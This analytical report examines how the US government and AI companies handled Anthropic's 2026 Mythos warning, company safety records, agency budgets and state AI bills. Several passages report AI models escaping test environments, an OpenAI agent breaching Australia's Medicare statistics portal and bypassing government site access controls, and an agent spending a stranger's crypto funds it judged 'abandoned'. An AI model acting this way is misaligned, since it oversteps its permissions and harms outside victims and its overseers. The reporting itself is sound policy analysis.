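The letter also fits what the Copenhagen School predicts when officials accept that an issue threatens national security. The government took an exceptional measure at once, without publishing its evidence. But two economic departments, Commerce and Treasury, were at the centre of the decision, whereas the theory suggests that the security agencies would take over. Axios reports that Bessent's allies thought Cairncross was moving too slowly and that Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved.

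Late in June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. DW cites a letter seen by Reuters in which Lutnick listed Anthropic's commitments, including looking for security risks and dealing with them. Lutnick said publicly that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic described closer collaboration on testing before release and on sharing information. The directive thus got Anthropic to give the government some of what the voluntary order had only invited companies to offer.

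### OpenAI's breach and Trump's "hoax"

In July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Nobody had stolen the models or deliberately misused them, whereas the officials' reported worries until then had been about hackers and foreign governments getting hold of a powerful model. Anthropic had admitted a similar incident in April. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Mythos had escaped its test environment, connected to the internet and posted details of how it had done so, but that incident had no outside victim.

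The breach has more of the features of a focusing event than anything else in the sequence. It had a named victim, and the company responsible admitted what happened. The June order would probably not have prevented the breach, because the order invites a review shortly before a company shares a model with outsiders, and these models escaped during testing.

Within days Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran were preparing their "kill switch" bill, which would create a legal basis for shutdowns like the one Lutnick had brought about with export controls. Meanwhile, the administration was narrowing its own programme, and in August it exempted Chinese open-weight models from testing under the June framework.

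Wiles and Bessent kept working on stronger measures. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reports that senior officials had met almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails. One idea was an industry-funded regulator. Trump rejected it after Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia advised against it, according to The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Cairncross had joined Wiles and Bessent by then, while Sacks remained on the other side.

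On 14 September Trump publicly called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”*, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. By then the loudest warnings were about AI escaping human control and threatening humanity, and few people were discussing the risks to water plants.

Two weeks later Trump hosted the company heads at the White House to sign an accord on AI safeguards. The Free Press Journal's *‘Unites States’* (2026) lists its layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to review them, outside assessments and a committee of independent board members. The companies also promised that their AI tools would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which sounds like a response to the July breach. The accord has no legal force. Hürriyet Daily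 News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Musk compared it to companies "grading each other's homework". Amodei signed it but said the risks were real and that how to address them was still under discussion.

The president had dismissed the danger, but he still signed a document about reducing it. He may have changed his mind, or he may have wanted something to show voters before the midterm elections, in which data centres had become an issue. A promise from the companies may also have been a convenient way to avoid a regulator.

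House members then formed an AI safety caucus on 19 November. A caucus is a voluntary group of members who share an interest. It can't pass a bill or force a company to hand over documents, so its creation is a sign of attention in Congress rather than action.

### Did the warning serve Anthropic?

Sacks had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". He meant that the company was encouraging rules that would suit it and burden its competitors. In April 2026 an unnamed official told Axios that Anthropic was using "fear tactics" about Mythos to find "friendly ears in the government", and that the tactics were working.

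The warning had commercial uses. Announcing that a model is too powerful to release is good advertising, and the organisations that got early access included some of the world's richest potential customers. Anthropic planned to charge them $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $125 per million of output. OpenAI, its main rival, was not in the group. The warning also got Amodei meetings with Wiles and Bessent while Anthropic was in court against the Pentagon. Anthropic had also given money to a political group that backs candidates who favour tighter AI rules.

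Anthropic answered in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it had publicised what the model could do in order to warn of a new level of threat. It had also given up general sales of its best model and committed up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The $100 million is at Anthropic's own prices, so the free use probably cost the company less. OpenAI also restricted access to its most advanced hacking model, which suggests that Anthropic was not alone in its concern, although OpenAI may have seen the same marketing advantage.

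The government held back the spread of Mythos and then took Anthropic's newest models off the market for 18 days, while competitors kept selling theirs. If the warning was a plan to capture the regulators, part of it went badly wrong. That doesn't prove Anthropic acted in good faith, because a company can just as easily misjudge a cynical plan.

Whether the warning was true matters more than Anthropic's motive for giving it, and some of it can be checked against later events. Anthropic correctly predicted in April that other developers would soon have models with similar abilities. By November, the House committees had evidence that a Chinese open-weight model roughly matched Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks.

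### Testing the explanations

A single case can count against an explanation of why officials respond to warnings if the explanation implies something that didn't happen, but it can't show how often a cause leads officials to respond. Reporters reconstructed this episode because the warning reached the president, and briefings that have no effect rarely get this kind of coverage. This could be the one company warning in 100 that officials didn't ignore.

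Trump rejected the order on 21 May and approved a nearly identical text on 1 June. The models' abilities, the danger to small towns, Anthropic's reputation and the rivalry with China were much the same on both days, so none of them can explain the change by itself. Between those dates, the review became shorter, Trump came to believe that the industry would accept it, and Wiles and Bessent had time to prepare the meeting. Since all this happened together, we can't tell which part led to the approval.

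The model's abilities better explain why the subject came up at all. Anthropic had been warning about AI for years, and in October Sacks could still dismiss the warnings as fearmongering. Six months later, the company had the attention of the vice president and the Treasury secretary. By then it could point to thousands of real software flaws, some of which security companies could examine for themselves. But if Anthropic is right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, the model's abilities don't explain the June directive well, because GPT-5.5 stayed online.

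The local frame clearly shaped the wording of the order, but its effect on the decision is harder to see. If the line about rural hospitals was already in the May draft, as the similarity of the two texts suggests, it didn't stop Trump from dropping that draft. Vance may also have chosen the example because he was already alarmed, in which case it shows how he passed the warning on, not what convinced him. The frame may still have mattered, since Trump dismissed the risk in September, when people were talking about the end of humanity. That would fit Trippenbach and colleagues' finding that extinction messages mobilise the public least. But by September he had also heard from Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang, which could also explain why he dismissed it.

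Officials who disliked Anthropic still thought it was good at its work, which is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that officials listen to people they like. During the dispute over military use, one Defense official told Axios that talks continued only because "these guys are that good". It also mattered who repeated the warning. One of Axios' sources said the private sector trusted Bessent as "a sober actor", and his worry about banks won over Wiles. An unpopular expert may therefore do best by convincing someone the decision-maker already trusts.

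Access to the president explains the timing of 21 May better than anything else, and it fits September too. But it was not always enough: Sacks was on the line on 1 June and lost to aides who also had access. He could delay a decision with one call when he spoke to Trump alone, but he had less success when the other side was present. Most of this evidence comes from officials who were angry with Sacks and had an interest in blaming him for a decision that Trump might have made anyway.

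Trump gave rivalry with China as his reason for dropping the order, but others cited the same rivalry in support of a review, a ban, a truce with Anthropic and negotiations with Beijing, so we can't predict from it which policy a president will choose. Sacks said that reviews would slow America down, while an unnamed official described Hegseth's camp as hawks who wanted to keep the technology from reaching China. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, wanted the government to make peace with Anthropic and help it prevent Chinese theft of its models. According to WIRED, Bessent was waiting for a domestic policy so that he could discuss a similar framework with Beijing.

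The government's own wish to use Mythos may be the most underrated explanation. In April, agencies asked the White House budget office whether they could use the model despite the Pentagon's blacklist. An administration official told Axios that every department except the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's tools, citing the Energy Department, which worries about Chinese attacks on the electricity grid. Intelligence agencies also break into foreign networks, so a model that finds unknown flaws is valuable to them for attack as well as defence. The June order closely reflects these interests. It gives officials early access to the best models and a say in who else gets it, but doesn't let them stop a release.

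The directive of 12 June fits this explanation less well, because it cut off American users along with everyone else. That may have been unintended, since the letter was aimed at foreigners and Anthropic had no way to exclude only them. When the government began to relent, it first restored access to Mythos 5 for American companies that defend computer networks.

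## Records: what AI companies say and what they do

Officials who can't check a company's warning can at least check whether the company acts as though it believes the warning. The Mythos episode left open whether Anthropic's concern was sincere. Years of promises, security plans, incident reports and lobbying are better evidence, though each measure of a company's priorities has a blind spot:

| Measure | What would suggest real concern | What it misses |
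|---|---|---|
| Written commitments | The company keeps a promise after it becomes costly | A company that promised nothing has nothing to break |
| Security levels | Skilled testers try to steal the weights and fail | Companies rarely publish the results |
| Staff and research | A large share of people and computing goes to safety | Companies define safety work differently, and a headcount doesn't show influence |
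| Speed of disclosure | Victims and governments hear about incidents quickly | A company that doesn't look for incidents has none to report |
| Lobbying | The company supports rules that would bind it too | Executives and trade associations can lobby in their own names |

A wide gap between what a company says and what it does is also different from bad conduct. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of ratings from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, quotes Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, calling warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics". Mistral does little about those risks, so its gap is small, yet it came last in the ratings. Anthropic came first but has made more promises that it could break. The gap helps officials judge how far to trust a company's warnings, but conduct matters more when they are judging whether its models are safe.

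### The pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy based on if-then rules. If a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, for example, the company would have to introduce stricter protection against misuse and theft. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protection in place in time.

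Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy replaces many hard requirements with public goals on which Anthropic will grade itself. Anthropic also promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Second, Washington had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest protections alone. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5, the highest security level, was not yet possible. Semafor's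 *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive, speaking more bluntly to TIME, saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The uncertainty is real and consistent with the inconclusive laboratory trial with novices. But uncertainty is usually a reason for caution, and Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases. If nobody can yet protect a model that needs SL5, a company could either drop its promise to do so or decline to build the model. Anthropic's choice to drop the promise makes sense only if a less careful rival would build the model anyway.

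In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which is not a commitment that outsiders can hold it to. The company also announced that it had met two of its new goals, one of which was to launch ambitious research projects on security. Launching a project is an easy goal to meet, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed ones.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned similar pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. All three say their main rivals, including those in China, would have to stop too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have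 built a lasting replacement.

### Grades for nine companies

The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, using public documents and a questionnaire that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The experts could choose how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average of the six area scores, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0.

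| Company | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | D− |

The institute is not neutral. Its indicators include whether a company endorsed the institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe, and whether the company filled in the questionnaire. The ratings also favour companies that publish a lot, because the institute can't always tell secrecy from poor practice or check that official accounts are true. The gap between the top three companies and the bottom five is probably too large for these problems to explain, but the order within each group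 is less reliable.

The experts noted that no company had tested the flagship model under review in a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that measures how much a model helps people do harm. Companies that warn about biological weapons had therefore left out the most direct test of that danger. Anthropic says such trials take so long that stronger models are available before the trials finish, which partly excuses the omission.

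There is even less evidence on staffing. When the institute asked how many technical staff worked mainly on safety, Z.ai answered "10+", while OpenAI and Anthropic named their teams without giving numbers. The foundation that grew out of OpenAI's original non-profit has promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year, with "AI resilience" as a core focus. But the money comes from a commitment that also covers health research, so the total doesn't show how much will go to safety.

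### What companies say about guarding their weights

The index includes almost nothing on model security because companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting weights. Outsiders therefore can't confidently say which of RAND's security levels a company has reached. Measuring weight security is also of little use for companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai, which publish their best weights.

Most of what companies publish about their security is plans. In October 2024 Anthropic described controls that would give employees only temporary access to model weights, after they gave a reason, used a hardware key and got a colleague's approval. Decoy weights would help catch intruders, and specialists would sweep offices for hidden surveillance devices. Anthropic called these descriptions non-binding, though it said many of the measures were already in place. Google DeepMind has tied its security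 requirements to RAND's levels, and the index's reviewers praised it for that. Those requirements show what protection the company thinks its models need, but not whether the models have it.

A company can also meet a standard by narrowing it. In May 2025, the month its stricter safeguards took effect, Anthropic changed a footnote about which insiders its security standard didn't have to protect against. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Meeting a modest standard may be better than missing an ambitious one, but an official who heard only that the stricter safeguards were active could wrongly assume that they protected against an engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

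Companies have a good reason for some of this secrecy, since a full description of their defences would help attackers. But they could let government testers examine the defences in confidence and publish only the level of protection reached.

### OpenAI's agents and the Australian portal

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI began publishing reports on misbehavior by agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 cases by 16 October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, an agent got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, an agent made a payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

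The best-documented delay followed a breach in Australia. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from emails and texts that the government later gave to parliament:

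| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency that runs the portal | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office hearing of it | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then emailed a public mailbox that receives security tips. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked this mailbox once a day, and that Sam Altman admitted to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, that OpenAI's procedures had fallen short. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes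 OpenAI as saying it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

OpenAI's priorities are clearest in the 29 days when it knew about the breach and could have sent a short warning while it investigated. The first 54 days are harder to judge, because OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of test and training runs, and a company that never did such a review would have a cleaner record. The government was responsible for the last nine days.

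OpenAI's reporting rules put cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track", which probably explains why its first six reports on 16 September left out the breach. Delaying publication can protect a victim whose system is still vulnerable, but it doesn't justify a delay in telling the victim.

The 19 cases do not cover everything either. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had sent more than 100 organisations notices about its agents by 26 September. OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. Reuters found that OpenAI officials knew its agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident.

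The safety index stopped collecting evidence two weeks before the Australian breach. Its reviewers had already criticised OpenAI because many employees were using the model before outside testers had finished their work, and they considered internal use a neglected danger. The agent that entered the portal was an internal one. OpenAI says it has since cut its models off from the live internet during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring.

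### Thousands of flaws and few recorded repairs

Anthropic restricted Mythos so that defenders could repair their software first. The company keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has found in open-source software, which allows a partial check on those repairs. The security company VulnCheck counted the ledger's entries as of 2 November in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported but that were not marked as fixed, so about 4% of the reported flaws had a recorded repair. Anthropic had recorded only 15 new fixes since September.

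VulnCheck also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, which puts the share fixed at less than 1%. That comparison is unfair because Anthropic had not yet reported most of those findings to anyone who could fix them.

Each project's maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to make the repairs. Anthropic can check a flaw, suggest a patch or pay for help, but the maintainers decide what goes into their software. In May the company described them as a major bottleneck and joined an existing open-source security project to help them sort reports, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026).

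By October Anthropic's own staff could not keep up either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that they had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Anthropic sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them in bulk, and released a tool that lets maintainers scan their own projects and sort the results. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities. Even when maintainers agree to this arrangement, it shifts the work of checking reports from a rich company to the people the company set out to help.

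The ledger also leaves out much of what the project may have achieved, because it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Anthropic says its partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. But that figure comes from a survey of some partners and doesn't show how many of the flaws were repaired.

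The ledger is therefore good evidence that flaws in open-source software have been found faster than they have been fixed, but it is of little use for judging the project as a whole. A better test of Anthropic's priorities would compare what it spends on checking and fixing flaws with what it spends on finding them.

### Lobbying

Supporting a safety law costs a company more than making a speech, at least if the law would apply to that company. Three state bills offer a comparison. California's SB 1047, which failed in 2024, would have required safety assessments of powerful models. California's later SB 53 requires companies to be more open about risks, and Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits. The Future of Life Institute has collected the companies' positions:

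| Company | What its leaders have said | What it did about the bills |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No company can yet reliably prevent misuse of models like Mythos | Sought changes to SB 1047, then gave it cautious support; endorsed SB 53 and SB 315 |
| OpenAI | Altman asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023 | Opposed SB 1047; endorsed SB 315 |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis wants the world to take AI risk as seriously as climate change | Opposed SB 1047; a trade association to which Google belongs opposed SB 315 |
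| xAI | Elon Musk has called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" | Mostly silent, though Musk himself backed SB 1047 |

Altman had changed his position by 2025, when he told Congress that requiring government approval for models would be "disastrous". In Google's case, it matters who is speaking, because Hassabis runs the AI laboratory but its parent company and trade associations do much of the lobbying.

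Companies and their executives can also influence the rules through elections. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz set up a super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs are American political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future has raised more than $125 million to fight "burdensome regulation", which it takes to include safety testing before release. It backs candidates who want a national framework instead of separate state rules. OpenAI says it does not directly fund any super PAC. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that plans to support 30 to 50 candidates.

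Anthropic's draft legislation complicates its record. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators of models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic had opposed federal attempts to do that in 2025. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

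The draft might have been a realistic attempt to get something through a Congress that had passed little. But lawmakers who had heard Anthropic's public warnings could fairly ask why its private proposal made it so hard for the government to stop a dangerous release.

### Resignations and a public accusation

Employees know things about a company that ratings can't measure. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported his resignation and quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company and called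 its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

People who give up well-paid jobs to criticise an employer are more credible for having done so. But they are a small and unrepresentative group, and colleagues with the same information chose to stay, though those colleagues have a financial reason to think well of the company. Hubinger's estimate is striking because it comes from someone who stayed, and it suggests that at least some of the concern inside Anthropic is genuine.

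On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, from safety researchers as well as people who want AI to develop faster. These signatories may agree that Anthropic's words and actions conflict but disagree about which should change. Anthropic had addressed the pledge in February, arguing that one company could not provide the strongest protections alone.

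The statement is consistent with the index that put Anthropic first, because a C+ can be the best of nine grades and still be too low for a technology the company itself considers dangerous.

### Why conduct falls short of the warnings

Competition explains the abandoned pledges well. Four companies weakened them, some made their promises depend on what rivals do, and an Anthropic executive gave competition as a reason. But a company held back only by its rivals should welcome a strict rule that binds all of them. Anthropic's support for state laws is more consistent with this than its draft bill is. OpenAI's record is mixed. Competition within the United States can't explain why Brockman's super PAC opposes testing requirements that would cover every American developer, though fear of losing to Chinese companies might.

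The evidence about investors' influence is mostly circumstantial. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October, and a binding promise to stop work could have put buyers off. But Fortune reported that the filing gives public shareholders almost no control. A trust elects most of the board, and a company the founders own holds 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything else. Investors' influence is easier to see in lobbying, since Andreessen Horowitz helped found Leading the Future.

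The thresholds are vague because of honest uncertainty, since tests that can neither establish nor rule out a danger are a poor basis for a rule that stops a company's work. But uncertainty about biology doesn't explain why OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about a breach it had already recorded.

Mensch, like Sacks, suspects large companies of stoking fear to win rules that shut out competitors. Anthropic's draft bill does not fit that aim well, because its weak rules would do little to keep newcomers out. The draft better fits a self-interested company that asks for regulation to gain a reputation for responsibility, then proposes rules it could easily follow. It also fits a sincere company that expected Congress to reject anything stronger. The promised rewrite could help distinguish between these explanations, especially if Anthropic makes it easier for the government to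 block a model as well as correcting the wording on state laws.

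## Records: what governments fund, staff and enact

Governments are easier to check than companies because they publish their budgets, staff numbers and laws. On 25 November 2026 a White House spokeswoman said that President Trump had made cybersecurity "a top national security priority", according to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026). That priority should show in the budgets of three American agencies: the model tester CAISI, the civilian cyber defence agency CISA, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, including those on advanced chips. UK AISI is included for comparison.

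| Agency | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Up to $10 million (2024 figure) | $11 million | $28 million requested |
| CISA | $2,873 million | $2,605 million | $2,487 million requested |
| BIS | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million requested |
| UK AISI | £66 million | £60 million planned | £60 million planned, plus a share of £120 million announced in October 2026 |

American budget years begin in October of the previous calendar year, and the British ones here begin in April. The American figures for 2027 are the administration's request from April 2026, which Congress can change.

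### A small tester and a shrinking defender

CAISI's budget is very small. Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposes compulsory testing, has raised more than eleven times as much as CAISI gets in a year. However, CAISI is favoured within its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) sets out a plan to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by 14%. CAISI's budget excludes the classified testing that the June executive order assigned to the NSA, so total American spending on testing models may be much higher.

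CAISI has had leadership problems as well as funding problems. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November the centre still had no permanent head (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*).

CISA has lost about a third of its staff. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* counts 3,395 employees in September 2024 and 2,285 in March 2026. In its 2027 request the administration proposed abolishing another 867 posts, many of them presumably vacant already.

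The size of the proposed budget cut depends on the baseline. MeriTalk put it at $707 million, citing the White House budget office. Cybersecurity Dive put it at $386 million, which matches the difference from 2025. Compared with what Congress eventually provided for 2026, the cut is $118 million. Critics and defenders of the administration could therefore give very different impressions of the cut while quoting correct figures.

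Cybersecurity Dive also reports that the request would shrink CISA's nationwide staff of security advisers and its training for people who run critical infrastructure. Two months after the request, the June executive order asked CISA to help small hospitals and banks, and those advisers would be the obvious people to do it.

The administration partly changed course in the autumn, after weeks of outages and cyberattacks. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* (2026) reports that CISA had added more than 200 people to critical roles, expected to hire over 400 more and had waived its hiring limits. If all 600 were additions to the March total, CISA would have about 2,885 staff, some 500 fewer than in 2024 and close to the 2,865 posts in the April request. The hiring drive may therefore fill the smaller agency that the administration had already planned,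 rather than reverse the cuts.

Michael LoSapio, the nominee to lead CISA, told senators in November that he didn't "necessarily believe more money means more security", according to MeriTalk's *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. He has a point, because budgets measure effort, not results. But the administration itself thought the agency was short of staff. In June the homeland security secretary had said that CISA probably needed around 600 more people, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (2026).

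### More money for export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has grown while the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has shrunk. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, BIS head Kessler (2026) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the bureau's enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and asked to raise enforcement posts from 299 to 669. A year earlier, *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) reported that each agent handled 26 cases on average, plus 19 leads.

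Congress gave BIS less than the administration requested for 2026. The request was for $303 million, which Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) calculated as $112 million more than the year before. BIS received $235 million, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). That covered about two-fifths of the increase it had requested.

Kessler's best evidence of tougher enforcement is that penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But annual totals depend heavily on a few large cases. Three settlements he mentions, with Applied Materials, Cadence and Bosch, total $383 million. BIS also investigates imports for possible tariffs and polices Chinese software in cars, so only part of its growth concerns AI. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether 669 is the right number of enforcement posts, because GAO, which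 audits the government for Congress, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan.

### Britain spends more

In October 2025, Britain's science and technology department planned to cut UK AISI's budget slightly, from £66 million that year to £60 million in each of the next four, enough "to maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). A year later, the government added £120 million. If it spreads the money evenly over those four years, AISI will get about £90 million a year. Even before the increase, AISI had roughly eight times CAISI's budget, according to ABC News.

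The extra money was part of a larger package. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the British technology trade association, reports more than £415 million for AI security, including £165 million to protect against AI-assisted biological threats. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also reports £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the package to concern over security incidents during OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests. It also reports that governments and companies had shut down websites two days before the announcement, after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. The shutdowns probably came too late to affect the sums, but the earlier incidents could have influenced them. The package is better evidence of priority than a speech,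 although the money has so far only been announced.

### From "safety" to "security"

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, promising a new team on criminal misuse and a closer partnership with the national security community (announcement reprinted in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*). That June, the US renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2026, the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

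The published evaluations suggest that the dangers the institutes test for have changed less than the institutes' names. In November 2024, before they were renamed, the two institutes jointly published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that covered biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards. UK AISI's 2026 work on how well open-weight models can hack continues this kind of testing.

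CAISI still measures hacking, but its most prominent evaluations since 2025 have been of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The DeepSeek evaluation also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, which has more to do with rivalry than with misuse. NIST's plan for the $28 million covers both purposes, listing cyber, chemical and biological threats and "America's technological and marketplace dominance".

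Published evaluations are an incomplete guide, because CAISI may test American models in confidence and criticise Chinese ones in public. ABC News reports that CAISI stopped publishing its findings, and that Congress began asking why in August 2026. Two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear political staff could alter or withhold results, while others hope being closer to the president will bring more money. Outsiders cannot judge which is happening while the reports stay unpublished.

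### 3,124 state bills

American states appear much busier than Washington. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, searched about 1.45 million state bills with two tiers of keywords and found 3,124 that were clearly about AI. They checked the search against the list kept by the National Conference of State Legislatures. A language model then sorted the bills into three kinds, and people checked its work:

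| Kind of bill | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory | 61.7% | 1,930 |
| Procedural: task forces, studies and reports | One in four | 780 |
| Promotional | The remainder, about 13% | 410 |

The count of 3,124 state AI bills is imperfect evidence that states are acting on AI, because about 780 of them create no substantive policy. Some of those may still be useful, since a good study can prepare the way for a law. But a legislature can also create a task force to respond to a worry without restricting or paying anyone.

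The count of 1,930 regulatory bills also overstates commitment. Introducing a bill takes little effort, and many never reach a vote. A sponsor who introduces the same failed bill three years in a row adds three to the total. A bill on faked campaign videos counts as much as one on dangerous models, and a bill counts as regulatory even if it provides no money for enforcement. Totals also vary with how researchers search for bills. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, tried to find every AI bill in the 50 states and counted 385, although the two studies may not cover the same years.

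Counting bills can also understate governments' commitment, because one law that binds the largest developers, such as California's SB 53, may matter more than hundreds of bills on other subjects. A better measure would track whether each bill passed, received funding and led to a penalty.

### New laws or old ones

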